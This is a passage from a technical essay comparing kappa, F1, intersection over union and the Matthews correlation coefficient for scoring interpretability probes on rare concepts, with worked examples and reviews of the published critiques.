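The scale doesn't carry over because when two people rate the same items, both make mistakes, and both sets of mistakes lower their agreement. Suppose each of them is right 85% of the time, independently, on items split equally between two categories. They will agree on 74.5% of the items, for a kappa of 0.49, which is "moderate" on the scale. If we compare one of them with the correct labels instead, the agreement is 85% and the kappa is 0.70, which is "substantial", even though that person's ability hasn't changed.

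Kappa also depends on the number of categories. In simulations by Bakeman and colleagues, pairs of observers who were 85% accurate had a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories but 0.69 with ten. The same cut-off therefore corresponds to different levels of accuracy depending on the number of categories and the rarity of the concept.

Probe B's kappa of 0.527 counts as moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. That label adds nothing to the figure, and it leaves out the fact that a probe with 200 "present" answers could have scored at most 0.662. When the labels come from human annotators, a more informative comparison is the kappa between two annotators on the same tokens. If the annotators reach only 0.6 with each other on what counts as causal, a probe that scores 0.6 against one of them isn't obviously failing.

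### Are the labels a second rater?

El-Yaniv and colleagues object to kappa because it treats a classifier and its labels symmetrically, like two human raters. Neither rater knows how often the other will use each category, so it makes sense to estimate chance agreement from how often each rater uses them. But a classifier's training data show how common each class is, which allows a better guess than a random one. If 99% of tokens are negative, the best guess is always "absent", and there is no reason to scatter 200 "present" answers at random. They think a classifier should be compared with the best guess based on class frequencies.

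Their measure, the prediction advantage, uses that benchmark and gives Probe B a score of −0.40. They proved that it is never higher than kappa when the positives are the smaller class, and that the two measures are equal on a balanced test set. They also took a nearly balanced breast cancer dataset, resampled it to make one class rarer, and flipped some labels at random. Over a range of settings, kappa was positive even though always predicting the larger class would have been more accurate than the classifier. They count these as cases where kappa failed to detect a useless classifier.

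Whether it failed depends on what "useless" means. Under the prediction advantage, Probe A scores 0, a probe that marks 200 tokens at random scores about −1.96, and Probe B falls between them. That ranking makes sense if all errors are equally bad. It is a poor guide to whether a direction carries information about the concept, because Probe A and the random probe carry equally little but get very different scores. Kappa gives Probe A 0, the random probe 0 on average, and Probe B 0.527.

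Powers uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that none of the symmetric kappas designed for raters suit classifiers. In a simulation, a classifier gives the correct label for 15% of cases and guesses at random on the rest. When 80% of the cases and 80% of the guesses are positive, kappa is 0.15, the share of cases labelled without guessing. If only 20% of the guesses are positive, kappa drops to 0.08, although that share is still 15%. Powers recommends informedness, which is 0.15 in both situations and is the score Peirce used for Finley's forecasts.

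This is a weakness of kappa, and it comes from the same dependence on q that lowers kappa's maximum. But informedness is just balanced accuracy on another scale, so it also puts Probe C slightly ahead of Probe B. Kappa penalizes Probe C's false alarms because it depends on q. For a rare concept, kappa therefore changes with the strictness of the threshold, while informedness barely changes even when a probe raises hundreds of false alarms.

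### When a worse classifier gets a higher kappa

Delgado and Tibau argue that kappa can fail to give the better classifier a higher score, even when all classifiers face the same labels, as they do in machine learning. If kappa did rank classifiers correctly, it might not matter that a single value is hard to interpret.

Their simplest example has one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and A false negatives. As A grows the classifier misses more and more positives, so its score ought to fall. Kappa is

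κ = 2(1 − A)/(4 + (1 + A)²),

which falls at first, reaches its lowest point near A = 3.8 and then climbs back towards zero. The table compares it with MCC, the correlation between answers and labels, which Delgado and Tibau recommend instead.

| Misses (A) | Positives in the test set | Accuracy | κ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 28.6% | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 21 | 8.7% | −0.09 | −0.45 |
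| 100 | 101 | 1.9% | −0.02 | −0.49 |

With 100 misses, the classifier is wrong about 101 of 103 cases, yet its kappa is higher than with four misses. This is again because the agreement expected by chance has changed. Almost every case is positive, but the classifier answers "positive" only twice, so even shuffling its answers would produce about 99 errors. Its 101 errors are therefore only slightly worse than chance.

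Delgado and Tibau show that the same thing happens in several other families of tables, some with three classes. They find that it happens when one type of error far outnumbers all the others, and conclude that nobody should use kappa to compare classifiers.

Their conclusion goes further than the examples. Every kappa in the part of the table where the order goes wrong is negative, and the formula in terms of counts shows that this is no accident when there are two classes:

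κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)].

Adding a miss increases the denominator and never increases the numerator, so kappa falls whenever the numerator is positive. Kappa can rise only when the numerator is negative, because a larger denominator then brings the value closer to zero. Kappa is also negative in all the three-class examples for which Delgado and Tibau tabulate values.

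The examples also change the labels. Going from four misses to 100 adds 96 positives to the test set, so the two classifiers are scored on different data. On a fixed test set, an extra miss turns a true positive into a false negative, and an extra false alarm turns a true negative into a false positive. Differentiating kappa with π held constant shows that either change always lowers kappa, even when it is already negative. So with two classes, a probe that makes all of another probe's errors and some more can't get a higher kappa on the same tokens.

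The counterexamples therefore don't affect the ranking of probes that do better than chance. They show that the size of a negative kappa means little, since a classifier that gets almost everything wrong can score −0.02. If a probe scores below zero by more than sampling error, it helps to check whether its direction or label coding is reversed.

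## F1: ignoring the true negatives

F1 leaves out easy negatives that the probe gets right, because it combines precision and recall, neither of which uses the count of true negatives. Kappa includes them but estimates how many the probe would get right by chance.

C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed the measure (in the form 1 − F) in a 1979 textbook to evaluate document search, where it hardly matters how many irrelevant documents the system rightly left out. According to Christen, Hand and Kirielle's *A Review of the F-Measure* (2023), a 1992 conference on extracting information from text adopted the measure and accidentally named it after a different function, F, in the same book.

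### From precision and recall to F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which means that its reciprocal is the ordinary mean of their reciprocals:

1/F1 = ½ × [(TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP] = (2TP + FP + FN)/(2TP).

Turning this upside down gives

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

Probe B has 80 true positives, 120 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its F1 is 160/300, or 0.533.

Probe A never predicts "present", so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. The formula for F1 in terms of counts still gives 0, because Probe A's 100 misses keep the denominator above zero. Software that calculates precision first has to assign it a value. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sets precision to 0 and prints a warning. Christen and colleagues use the same convention.

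F1 itself becomes 0/0 only when the test set has no positives and the probe marks nothing. Scikit-learn returns 0 by default here too, although the probe has made no errors. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, warn that undefined values can crash software or, worse, mislead users who don't notice them. Someone who averages F1 over hundreds of rare concepts can easily be misled, because every concept missing from the test set may add a zero.

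### Why the weaker value dominates

A number's reciprocal grows quickly as the number approaches zero, so a very low precision or recall pulls the harmonic mean down. F1 can never be more than twice the smaller of the two. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) compares a model with 80% precision and 80% recall to one with 60% precision and 100% recall. The ordinary mean is 80% for both, but F1 is 80% for the first and 75% for the second. The gap between the ordinary mean and F1 is much larger when precision or recall is tiny, as one of them often is for rare concepts.

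| | Precision | Recall | Ordinary mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A (always absent) | 0/0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Probe B | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| Probe C | 0.083 | 0.900 | 0.492 | 0.153 |
| Causality probe | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Finley's forecasts | 0.280 | 0.549 | 0.415 | 0.371 |
| Always present, 1% prevalence | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.505 | 0.020 |

The ordinary mean of precision and recall ranks a probe that marks every token "present" above Probe C, even though Probe C concentrates its "present" answers on the right tokens. F1 ranks Probe C higher.

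Van Rijsbergen based his argument for the harmonic mean on users' preferences. Someone might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but would not make the same trade again. Christen and colleagues reply that the geometric mean also has this property, so the argument doesn't favor the harmonic mean over it. Flach and Kull give a better reason in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*. F1 can also be written as TP/(TP + (FP + FN)/2), so taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall amounts to taking the ordinary mean of the two error counts, FP and FN.

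### What leaving out the true negatives buys and costs

Suppose a researcher adds 90,000 tokens of easy text to the test set, and Probe B correctly marks all of them "absent". Its accuracy rises from 98.6% to 99.86%, but its F1 stays at 0.533. Adding negatives can't raise F1, and it lowers F1 if the probe wrongly marks any of them "present". Ignoring true negatives is useful when the number of negatives is arbitrary, as it often is when researchers label every token of a text and could have stopped a chapter earlier or later.

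The drawback is that F1 does not show how many negatives the probe had to reject. Probe B raises 120 false alarms among 9,900 negatives. A probe with the same 80 hits, 20 misses and 120 false alarms on a test set with only 200 negatives would also score 0.533, even though it would mark 60% of the negatives "present". On that smaller test set, a probe that marked everything "present" would score 0.50.

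F1 also doesn't show how a probe's errors divide into misses and false alarms. Christen and colleagues give three confusion matrices for 300 positives and 700 negatives, all with an F1 of 0.769. One classifier has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.65, with 12 false alarms, while another has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.93, with 148 false alarms. If the positives are cancer patients, that difference matters to the healthy people who get a false alarm. Christen and colleagues therefore advise against reporting F1 without precision and recall, and recommend it only where correct answers on the negative class don't matter.

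Critics disagree about how serious the omission is. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, writes that F1 rests on a mistake and is unsuitable in most contexts. Hand and colleagues, answering an earlier paper by Powers, say that ignoring the true negatives is a property of the measure and becomes a shortcoming only if it doesn't suit the research question. Their view seems right for probes. Someone who wants to know which tokens a direction picks out has little interest in the thousands it correctly passes over, but anyone testing whether the direction separates two classes needs to know how many negatives there were.

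### No fixed chance level

A probe that marks a random share θ of the tokens "present" has an expected precision of π and an expected recall of θ. Flach and Kull show that its F1 is

F1 = 2πθ/(π + θ).

The expected F1 from guessing rises with θ, so the best way to guess is to mark everything "present", which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). For accuracy on a rare concept, the best guess was to mark everything "absent".

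| Prevalence | F1 of always-present | F1 of guessing "present" at the prevalence rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a constant baseline as perhaps the most important of the less obvious properties of a measure. Kappa, MCC and balanced accuracy have it, but F1 does not.

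At a prevalence of 1%, the lack of a fixed baseline does little harm, because every guessing strategy scores close to zero. Probe B's 0.533 is far above chance. But researchers often build balanced test sets for concepts that are rare in ordinary text, and on such a set an F1 of 0.65 is lower than the score from always answering "present". A reader needs the prevalence to interpret an F1 score, and can easily calculate the always-present score from it.

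F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If "absent" becomes the positive class, the true negatives take the place of the true positives:

F1 for "absent" = 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN).

Probe B now scores 0.993 and Probe A 0.995, so the always-absent probe is ahead, as it was for accuracy. For a rare concept, F1 is informative only when the rare class is the positive one. Most researchers set it up that way, but software doesn't always do so.

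### Weighting misses more heavily

Van Rijsbergen's original measure had a parameter, β, for how much more a user cares about recall than about precision. In counts, the general version is

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP/[(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP].

Fβ equals precision at β = 0 and approaches recall as β grows. F1 is the case β = 1. Because β is squared in the formula, F2 gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm.

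| | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe B | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Probe C | 0.102 | 0.153 | 0.304 |

Probe C scores a higher Fβ than Probe B only when β is above about 8.3, which gives a miss the weight of 68 false alarms, compared with 99 under balanced accuracy. Fβ requires the researcher to choose β openly, which is an advantage, although in practice most people leave it at 1.

### Intersection over union

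Computer vision researchers often compare a predicted region with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the area that either covers. For a probe, this is

J = TP/(TP + FP + FN) = F1/(2 − F1).

It is also known as the Jaccard coefficient, and Hand and colleagues list four other names, including threat score and critical success index. Gilbert used it in the 1884 dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts, which score 28/123, or 0.23.

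J always increases with F1, so the two rank any set of probes in the same order. J is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Probe B's J is 80/220, or 0.364, which means that of all the tokens that have the concept or that Probe B marked, 36.4% meet both conditions. F1 is not such a simple proportion, and Christen and colleagues recommend J to anyone who wants a score with a direct meaning. Gösgens and colleagues add that 1 − J is a true distance, so two sets of answers that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. 1 − F1 doesn't have this property.

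J also determines how much a miss lowers F1 relative to a false alarm. On a fixed test set, finding one more positive raises F1 by about as much as removing 1/J false alarms, which is 2.75 for Probe B and about 12 for Probe C. These rates are very close to those for kappa.

### Weights that change with the probe

F1 appears to give precision and recall equal importance. David Hand and Peter Christen dispute this, and Christen and colleagues set out their objection in full. Any F1 score can be rewritten as a weighted ordinary mean,

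F1 = p × recall + (1 − p) × precision, where p = precision/(precision + recall).

Comparing the two probes by F1 means giving recall a weight p of one third for Probe B and 0.085 for Probe C. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. They argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem, and that nobody would call recall twice as important as precision for a neural network but half as important for a random forest.

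The effect on improvements is even larger than p suggests, because p also changes when precision or recall changes. Raising precision by one percentage point increases Probe B's F1 about four times as much as raising recall by one point, and Probe C's more than 100 times as much.

Flach and Kull's work, which predates the objection, contains one possible answer. The weights vary only if F1 is treated as an ordinary mean. They are fixed at one half for the reciprocals of precision and recall, and Flach and Kull build a scale on this fact:

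precision gain = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × FP/TP

recall gain = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × FN/TP

The plain average of the two gains ranks probes on a given test set exactly as F1 does, with the same weights for every probe. But the average is awkward to use for rare concepts, because Probe B gets 0.991 and Probe C 0.944, and both sound excellent. For a researcher who thinks in percentage points of precision and recall, the trade-off between the two still changes from probe to probe.

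Van Rijsbergen might have answered that the rate is supposed to change. When 11 of 12 "present" answers are wrong and the probe already finds 90% of the positives, most people would rather improve precision than recall. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the exact rate in F1.

Christen and colleagues suggest replacing F1 with an ordinary weighted mean of precision and recall, with weights the researcher chooses in advance and a default of one half. This looks worse than the problem it solves, because the ordinary mean ranked an always-present probe above Probe C. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, give a more general reason to avoid it. They tested several scores against a set of axioms for meaningful rankings and found that every Fβ satisfies them, but the ordinary and geometric means do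 not.

Another suggestion from Christen and colleagues works better for probes: set each probe's threshold so that all the probes mark the same number of tokens. This makes p the same for every probe, so the objection no longer applies. If the number of marked tokens equals the number of positives, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

Piérard and colleagues also object that F1 is rarely the best compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by recall. They define the best compromise as the Fβ ranking that is equally far from both, where distance is the number of pairs ordered differently. In their real data, about 60 methods separated moving objects from the background in each of 53 videos. For pairs of methods that precision and recall ranked differently, F1 gave the same order as the best compromise about 78% of the time on average, and only 52% of the time on the worst video. The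 best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79.

They also prove that F1 ranks classifiers by precision alone as the prevalence approaches zero, which sounds alarming for rare concepts. Their geometry shows when this matters. On a fixed test set, F1 ranks probes in the order of

recall/[false-positive rate + π/(1 − π)].

At a prevalence of 1%, the added constant is about 0.01. This is small compared with probe C's false-positive rate of 0.10, so F1 ranks probes like C almost entirely by precision. Probe B's false-positive rate is only 0.012, so the constant nearly doubles the denominator and recall still influences the ranking. The theorem holds the false-positive rates fixed as the concept gets rarer, but anyone using a probe for a rare concept would normally raise the threshold too. When Piérard and colleagues simulated only classifiers with a false-positive rate below the prevalence and a recall above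 it, F1 ranked at least 88% of the disputed pairs the same way as the best compromise.

### Averaging over many concepts

A study that probes for many concepts usually reports an average F1, and Gösgens and colleagues describe three ways to calculate it. Macro averaging takes the plain mean of the F1 scores, so every concept counts equally. Weighted averaging weights each score by the concept's share of the positives. Micro averaging adds up the counts for all concepts and calculates a single F1 from the totals.

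Suppose a researcher probes the same 10,000 tokens for a second, common concept. This concept has 2,000 positives, and its probe has 1,800 hits, 200 misses and 200 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. The table shows the averages with Probe B and with Probe A as the probe for the rare concept.

| Average over both concepts | With Probe B | With Probe A |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.717 | 0.450 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.883 | 0.857 |
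| Micro-F1 | 0.874 | 0.878 |

Replacing Probe B with a probe that never finds the rare concept raises the micro average slightly. Probe B adds 80 hits to the totals but also 120 false alarms, and its precision is too low to improve a pooled score that is already high. Only the macro average falls sharply. The macro average is therefore the most useful of the three for rare concepts, although it gives a concept with a handful of positives as much weight as a well-measured one.

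Micro-F1 is the same as accuracy when every token gets exactly one label from a list. Grandini and colleagues derive this from the totals, and the reason is simple. Each error is a false positive for the class that the classifier chose and a false negative for the class that it should have chosen. With E errors, the totals of false positives and false negatives are both E, so

micro-F1 = 2TP/(2TP + 2E) = TP/(TP + E),

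which is the share of tokens labelled correctly. The equality no longer holds if tokens can have several labels, or if the researcher leaves a class such as "none of these" out of the totals.

Micro-F1 also equals accuracy for a single probe if the software treats "present" and "absent" as two classes and averages over both. Probe A then has a micro-F1 of 0.990 and Probe B 0.986. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.497 and 0.763, so a macro-F1 of about 0.5 for a rare concept may come from a probe that, like Probe A, never finds it.

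"Macro-F1" also has two definitions. Gösgens and colleagues define it as the mean of the F1 scores, while Grandini and colleagues define it as the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. If one probe has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, both have an F1 of 0.18, so the first definition gives 0.18. Precision and recall both average 0.50 across the two probes, so the second definition gives 0.50.

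Flach and Kull object to any plain averaging of F1, because F1 is on a harmonic scale. The choice of scale can change which model has the higher average. Intersection over union, for example, always ranks individual probes in the same order as F1, but it can rank averages differently. Suppose one model has an F1 of 0.50 on each of two concepts, and another has 0.95 and 0. The first has the higher mean F1, 0.50 against 0.475, but after conversion to intersection over union, the second has the higher mean, 0.45 against 0.33.

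### How interpretability researchers use F1

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used F1 as the main score for their probes, many of which read a single neuron, because they considered the positive class more important than the negative one. They also calculated MCC and got largely the same results. When the fit was poor, they used precision and recall to work out how the neuron's concept differed from the label.

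A neuron found by probing Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, for passive verbs had high recall and low precision. It responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, so its concept was broader than the label. Another neuron, found by probing for verbs in general, had high precision and low recall. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones, so its concept was narrower than the label. F1 alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of mismatch.

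Like the passive-verb neuron, all the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision. But they responded to many unrelated phrases rather than to a broader concept. The only way to tell a broad concept from a mixture is to look at the false positives.

A high F1 can also mislead. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers when tested against randomly chosen tokens from elsewhere in the papers. But titles made up less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare that a random sample of negatives contains very few of them. If every activation counted as a "present" answer, the neuron's precision on full papers would be below one half and its F1 below 0.67.

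Researchers later used F1 to match the features of sparse autoencoders to known concepts. One group trained autoencoders on models that play chess and Othello, and wrote code to label about 1,000 properties of the board, such as whether a knight stands on a certain square. For each property, they found the highest F1 that any feature achieved, then averaged these scores. In a second test, they reconstructed the whole board using features with a precision of at least 95%, without requiring high recall from any single feature. For example, a feature that is active only in one chess opening can reliably identify a knight's square but miss most other games where a knight stands there.

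The chess work also shows that a score can be inflated when it isn't corrected for chance. An autoencoder trained on the model's first layer, which has very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so the position in the text is enough to guess where they are. When the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

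Biologists have since applied the same kind of matching to proteins. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. They compared the autoencoders' features with annotations from UniProt, a protein database, trying thresholds for each pair in steps of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each annotation, they chose the feature with the highest F1 on validation data and counted a match if its F1 on separate test data was at least 0.5. The separate test data matters because the best of thousands of features will look good partly by luck on the data used to choose it.

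Their better autoencoder matched 29.1% of the annotated concepts, compared with 0.8% for single neurons in ESM-2, another protein model. When they measured recall by whole protein complexes instead of by tokens, the figures rose to 53.2% and 19.7%. A feature that marks only part of an annotated region loses recall on every token it misses, but it can still count as detecting the complex. The rise suggests that many features are narrower than the annotations, as the verb neuron was.

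The cut-off of 0.5 is fairly generous. It corresponds to an intersection over union of one third, so a feature can make two errors for every hit and still count as a match.

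## How kappa and F1 are related, and when they disagree

Probe B has an F1 of 0.533 and a kappa of 0.527. Kappa was originally a correction to accuracy and F1 a score for document search, but correcting F1 for chance also gives kappa. The two figures are close because the F1 expected by chance is very low for a rare concept.

### Kappa is F1 with chance removed

Shuffling a probe's answers among the test inputs leaves π and q unchanged, and on average a share πq of the inputs become true positives. Written in shares, F1 is 2(TP/N)/(π + q). The denominator doesn't change when the answers move around, so the average F1 of the shuffled answers is

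c = 2πq/(π + q).

The correction that turned accuracy into kappa, applied to F1, gives

(F1 − c)/(1 − c) = 2(TP/N − πq)/(π + q − 2πq).

The numerator on the right equals p_o − p_e and the denominator equals 1 − p_e, so the whole expression is kappa:

κ = (F1 − c)/(1 − c).

For Probe B, c is 0.0004/0.03 = 0.0133, and (0.5333 − 0.0133)/(1 − 0.0133) = 0.527.

Accuracy, F1, kappa and the prediction advantage of El-Yaniv and colleagues can all be calculated by dividing the probe's error rate by a quantity that depends on the metric, then subtracting the result from one. Probe B's error rate is 0.014.

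| Measure | Divisor of the error rate | Divisor for Probe B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| F1 | π + q | 0.0300 | 0.533 |
| κ | π + q − 2πq | 0.0296 | 0.527 |
| Prediction advantage | π | 0.0100 | −0.40 |

Probe B makes 140 errors. F1 compares this with the 300 errors it would make if all 200 of its "present" answers were wrong, and kappa compares it with the 296 expected if those answers were assigned at random. The two baselines differ by four errors because random answers would correctly identify two positives on average, and each of these removes one miss and one false alarm.

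Statisticians have known this for decades, though they usually call F1 the Dice coefficient. Warrens (2008), in *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*, credits Fleiss (1975) and Zegers (1986) with showing that accuracy and F1 both become kappa after correction for chance. Albatineh and colleagues (2006) found a more general rule for all measures that, for fixed π and q, have the form λ + μ × accuracy. Two such measures become identical after correction if they have the same value of (1 − λ)/μ, which is the accuracy at which a measure reaches 1. This value is 1 for both accuracy and F1, since F1 has μ = 1/(π + q) and λ = 1 − μ.

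Warrens extended the list from three measures to ten. The additions include F1 with "absent" as the positive class and macro-F1, the mean of the two F1 scores. Probe B scores 0.533, 0.993 and 0.763 on the three versions of F1, and correcting any of them for chance gives 0.527. The list also includes 2p_o − 1, which is Byrt and colleagues' prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, so correcting that for chance gives ordinary kappa. Intersection over union ranks probes in the same order as F1, but it isn't part of the family because it isn't a linear function of accuracy.

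The rule holds for any definition of chance, but it gives kappa only if chance means shuffling. With Scott's definition, all ten measures become Scott's pi, which is 0.526 for Probe B. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) explain in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that a corrected score is sure to average zero under guessing if the model of guessing holds fixed every quantity it takes from the data. Shuffling takes π and q from the data and keeps them fixed. Scott's model takes their average and then lets both vary, and Scott's pi does not average exactly zero.

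Lippitt and colleagues prove a similar result for scores measured in standard deviations from chance. Shuffling Probe B's answers gives two hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so its 80 hits are 56 standard deviations above chance. Accuracy, F1 and kappa all give this same figure. A test that compares a probe with shuffled versions of its own answers therefore gives the same p-value for all three, and the choice of metric affects only how large the effect looks and how probes rank.

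### The gap is at most twice the prevalence

Rearranging the identity gives the difference between the two scores:

F1 − κ = c(1 − κ).

Kappa is therefore never higher than F1, and for a probe that does at least as well as chance, the difference is at most c. Since q/(π + q) is less than one, c is less than 2π. For such a probe, F1 and kappa differ by less than 0.02 at a prevalence of 1%, and by less than 0.002 at 0.1%.

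This also limits how often kappa and F1 can rank two probes differently. If a probe beats chance and its F1 is higher than another's by more than 2π, its kappa is higher too. At 1% prevalence, the two measures can rank probes differently only when their F1 scores are within 0.02 of each other.

For example, suppose another probe marks 50 tokens of Probe B's test set as "present", 40 of them correctly. Its F1 is 80/150, the same as Probe B's. Its kappa is 0.530, slightly above Probe B's 0.527, because it marks fewer tokens and chance explains less of its score. This difference is smaller than the effect of one more hit on Probe B's kappa, so it isn't a good reason to choose one probe over the other.

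For the same reason, kappa rises towards F1 when a researcher adds easy negatives. Both π and q shrink and c goes to zero, while F1 doesn't change. With the extra 90,000 negatives from the previous section, Probe B's kappa is 0.5327 and its F1 is still 0.5333. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, pointed out this convergence for studies in which experts mark phrases in a text. Such studies have no well-defined number of negatives, so kappa can't be calculated, but F1 can. *F-measure*, a glossary entry on agreement between raters, gives the similar case of two raters who divide a text into different segments.

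The identity applies to a single yes/no concept. With several classes, kappa is still accuracy corrected for chance, but it is no longer macro-F1 corrected for chance. Gösgens and colleagues ran 18 algorithms on a dataset of proteins in ten classes, the largest with 463 examples and the smallest with five. Kappa and macro-F1 ranked 10.5% of algorithm pairs differently, while kappa and accuracy ranked only 4.6% differently. A researcher who trains one probe to choose among several concepts can't assume kappa and F1 are interchangeable, even if every concept but one is rare.

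### A reversal on a common concept

At a prevalence of 40%, the limit of 2π is 0.8, which is no longer very informative. The two probes below share a test set of 400 positives and 600 negatives.

| | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 390 | 210 |
| False negatives | 10 | 190 |
| False positives | 400 | 40 |
| True negatives | 200 | 560 |
| Precision | 0.494 | 0.840 |
| Recall | 0.975 | 0.525 |
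| F1 | 0.655 | 0.646 |
| Chance F1 (c) | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| κ | 0.265 | 0.489 |

Probe X has a slightly higher F1, but Probe Y has a much higher kappa. Probe X answers "present" for 790 of 1,000 inputs. Randomly shuffling its answers across the inputs would still give an F1 of 0.531, and always answering "present" would give 0.571. Most of Probe X's F1 therefore comes from how often it answers "present" rather than from which inputs it labels "present".

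Kappa ranks the two probes more sensibly if the question is whether a probe distinguishes inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Probe X marks two thirds of the negatives as positive, and its accuracy of 59% is below the 60% that a probe would get by always answering "absent". F1's ranking also depends on which class counts as positive. With "absent" as the positive class, Probe X's F1 is 0.494 and Probe Y's is 0.830, while their kappas stay the same.

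Probe X could still be the better first filter if a person then reads everything it marks. It has 180 fewer misses than Probe Y and 360 more false alarms, so it does less harm overall if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. But that is a reason to weight the errors by how much harm they do. It doesn't support using F1, because F1 ranks Probe X higher whether or not misses are worse for the user.

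Neither kappa nor F1 shows which probe has the better direction. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same spread, Probe X's counts imply that the two means are 1.53 standard deviations apart, and Probe Y's counts imply 1.56. The probes could easily be the same direction with different thresholds.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A third measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient or MCC, often appears as an alternative to both. It is the ordinary correlation between the labels and the probe's answers, with "present" coded as 1 and "absent" as 0. In counts,

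MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) equals 1 for perfect answers, −1 for answers that are all wrong, and 0 on average for guessing. B. W. Matthews introduced it to evaluate predictions of protein structure, but statisticians already knew it as the phi coefficient. The formula gives 0/0 for a probe that always answers "absent". Chicco and Jurman replace the zero counts with a tiny number and let that number approach zero, which gives an MCC of 0 (*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, 2020).

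Delgado and Tibau show that kappa and MCC are two ways of averaging the same pair of numbers. These numbers turn out to be recall and precision, each corrected for chance:

corrected recall = (recall − q)/(1 − q)

corrected precision = (precision − π)/(1 − π)

Random guessing has a recall of q and a precision of π, so both numbers are 0 for guessing, and they are at most 1. Kappa is their harmonic mean, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of ordinary precision and recall. MCC is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), with a minus sign if the probe does worse than chance. For Probe B, the two numbers are 0.796 and 0.394, so kappa is 0.527 and MCC is 0.560.

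| | F1 | κ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe B | 0.533 | 0.527 | 0.560 |
| Probe C | 0.153 | 0.137 | 0.256 |
| Causality probe | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.610 |
| Finley's forecasts | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.377 |
| Probe X | 0.655 | 0.265 | 0.371 |
| Probe Y | 0.646 | 0.489 | 0.519 |

MCC is at least as high as kappa for any probe that beats chance, because a geometric mean is never below the harmonic mean of the same two numbers. The two metrics are equal when the probe has as many misses as false alarms. The gap between them grows as precision and recall diverge. Probe C, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.08, has an MCC almost twice its kappa.

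As a concept gets rarer with precision and recall unchanged, the corrections for chance disappear. Kappa then approaches F1, and MCC approaches √(precision × recall), which is 0.566 for Probe B, so the difference between kappa and MCC remains. Suppose another probe marks 100 tokens in Probe B's test set and is right about 54 of them. Its F1 (0.540) and kappa (0.535) are higher than Probe B's, but its MCC (also 0.535) is lower than Probe B's 0.560.

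So for a rare concept, choosing between kappa and MCC can matter more than choosing between kappa and F1. MCC penalizes a probe less when only one of precision and recall is high. In this example, Probe B has 26 fewer misses and 74 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm. There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about MCC, because as the concept gets rarer, MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, which failed the ranking axioms of Piérard and colleagues, while F1 passed.

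### The case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over F1 and accuracy for all yes/no classification, mainly because MCC is high only if a classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. They illustrate this with six invented confusion matrices. The table below shows four of them, with a kappa column added for comparison.

| Positives / negatives | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | κ |
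|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 / 9 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 50 / 50 | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 / 90 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| 11 / 89 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

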